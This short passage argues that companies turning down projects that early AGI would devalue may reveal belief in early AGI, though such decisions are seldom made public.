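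Turning down a project that early AGI would make less valuable may suggest belief in early AGI, just as investing in one suggests doubt. There are many more such projects than pure bets on AGI, so the sums could be large. But companies turn down projects all the time, and outsiders seldom hear which ones or why.
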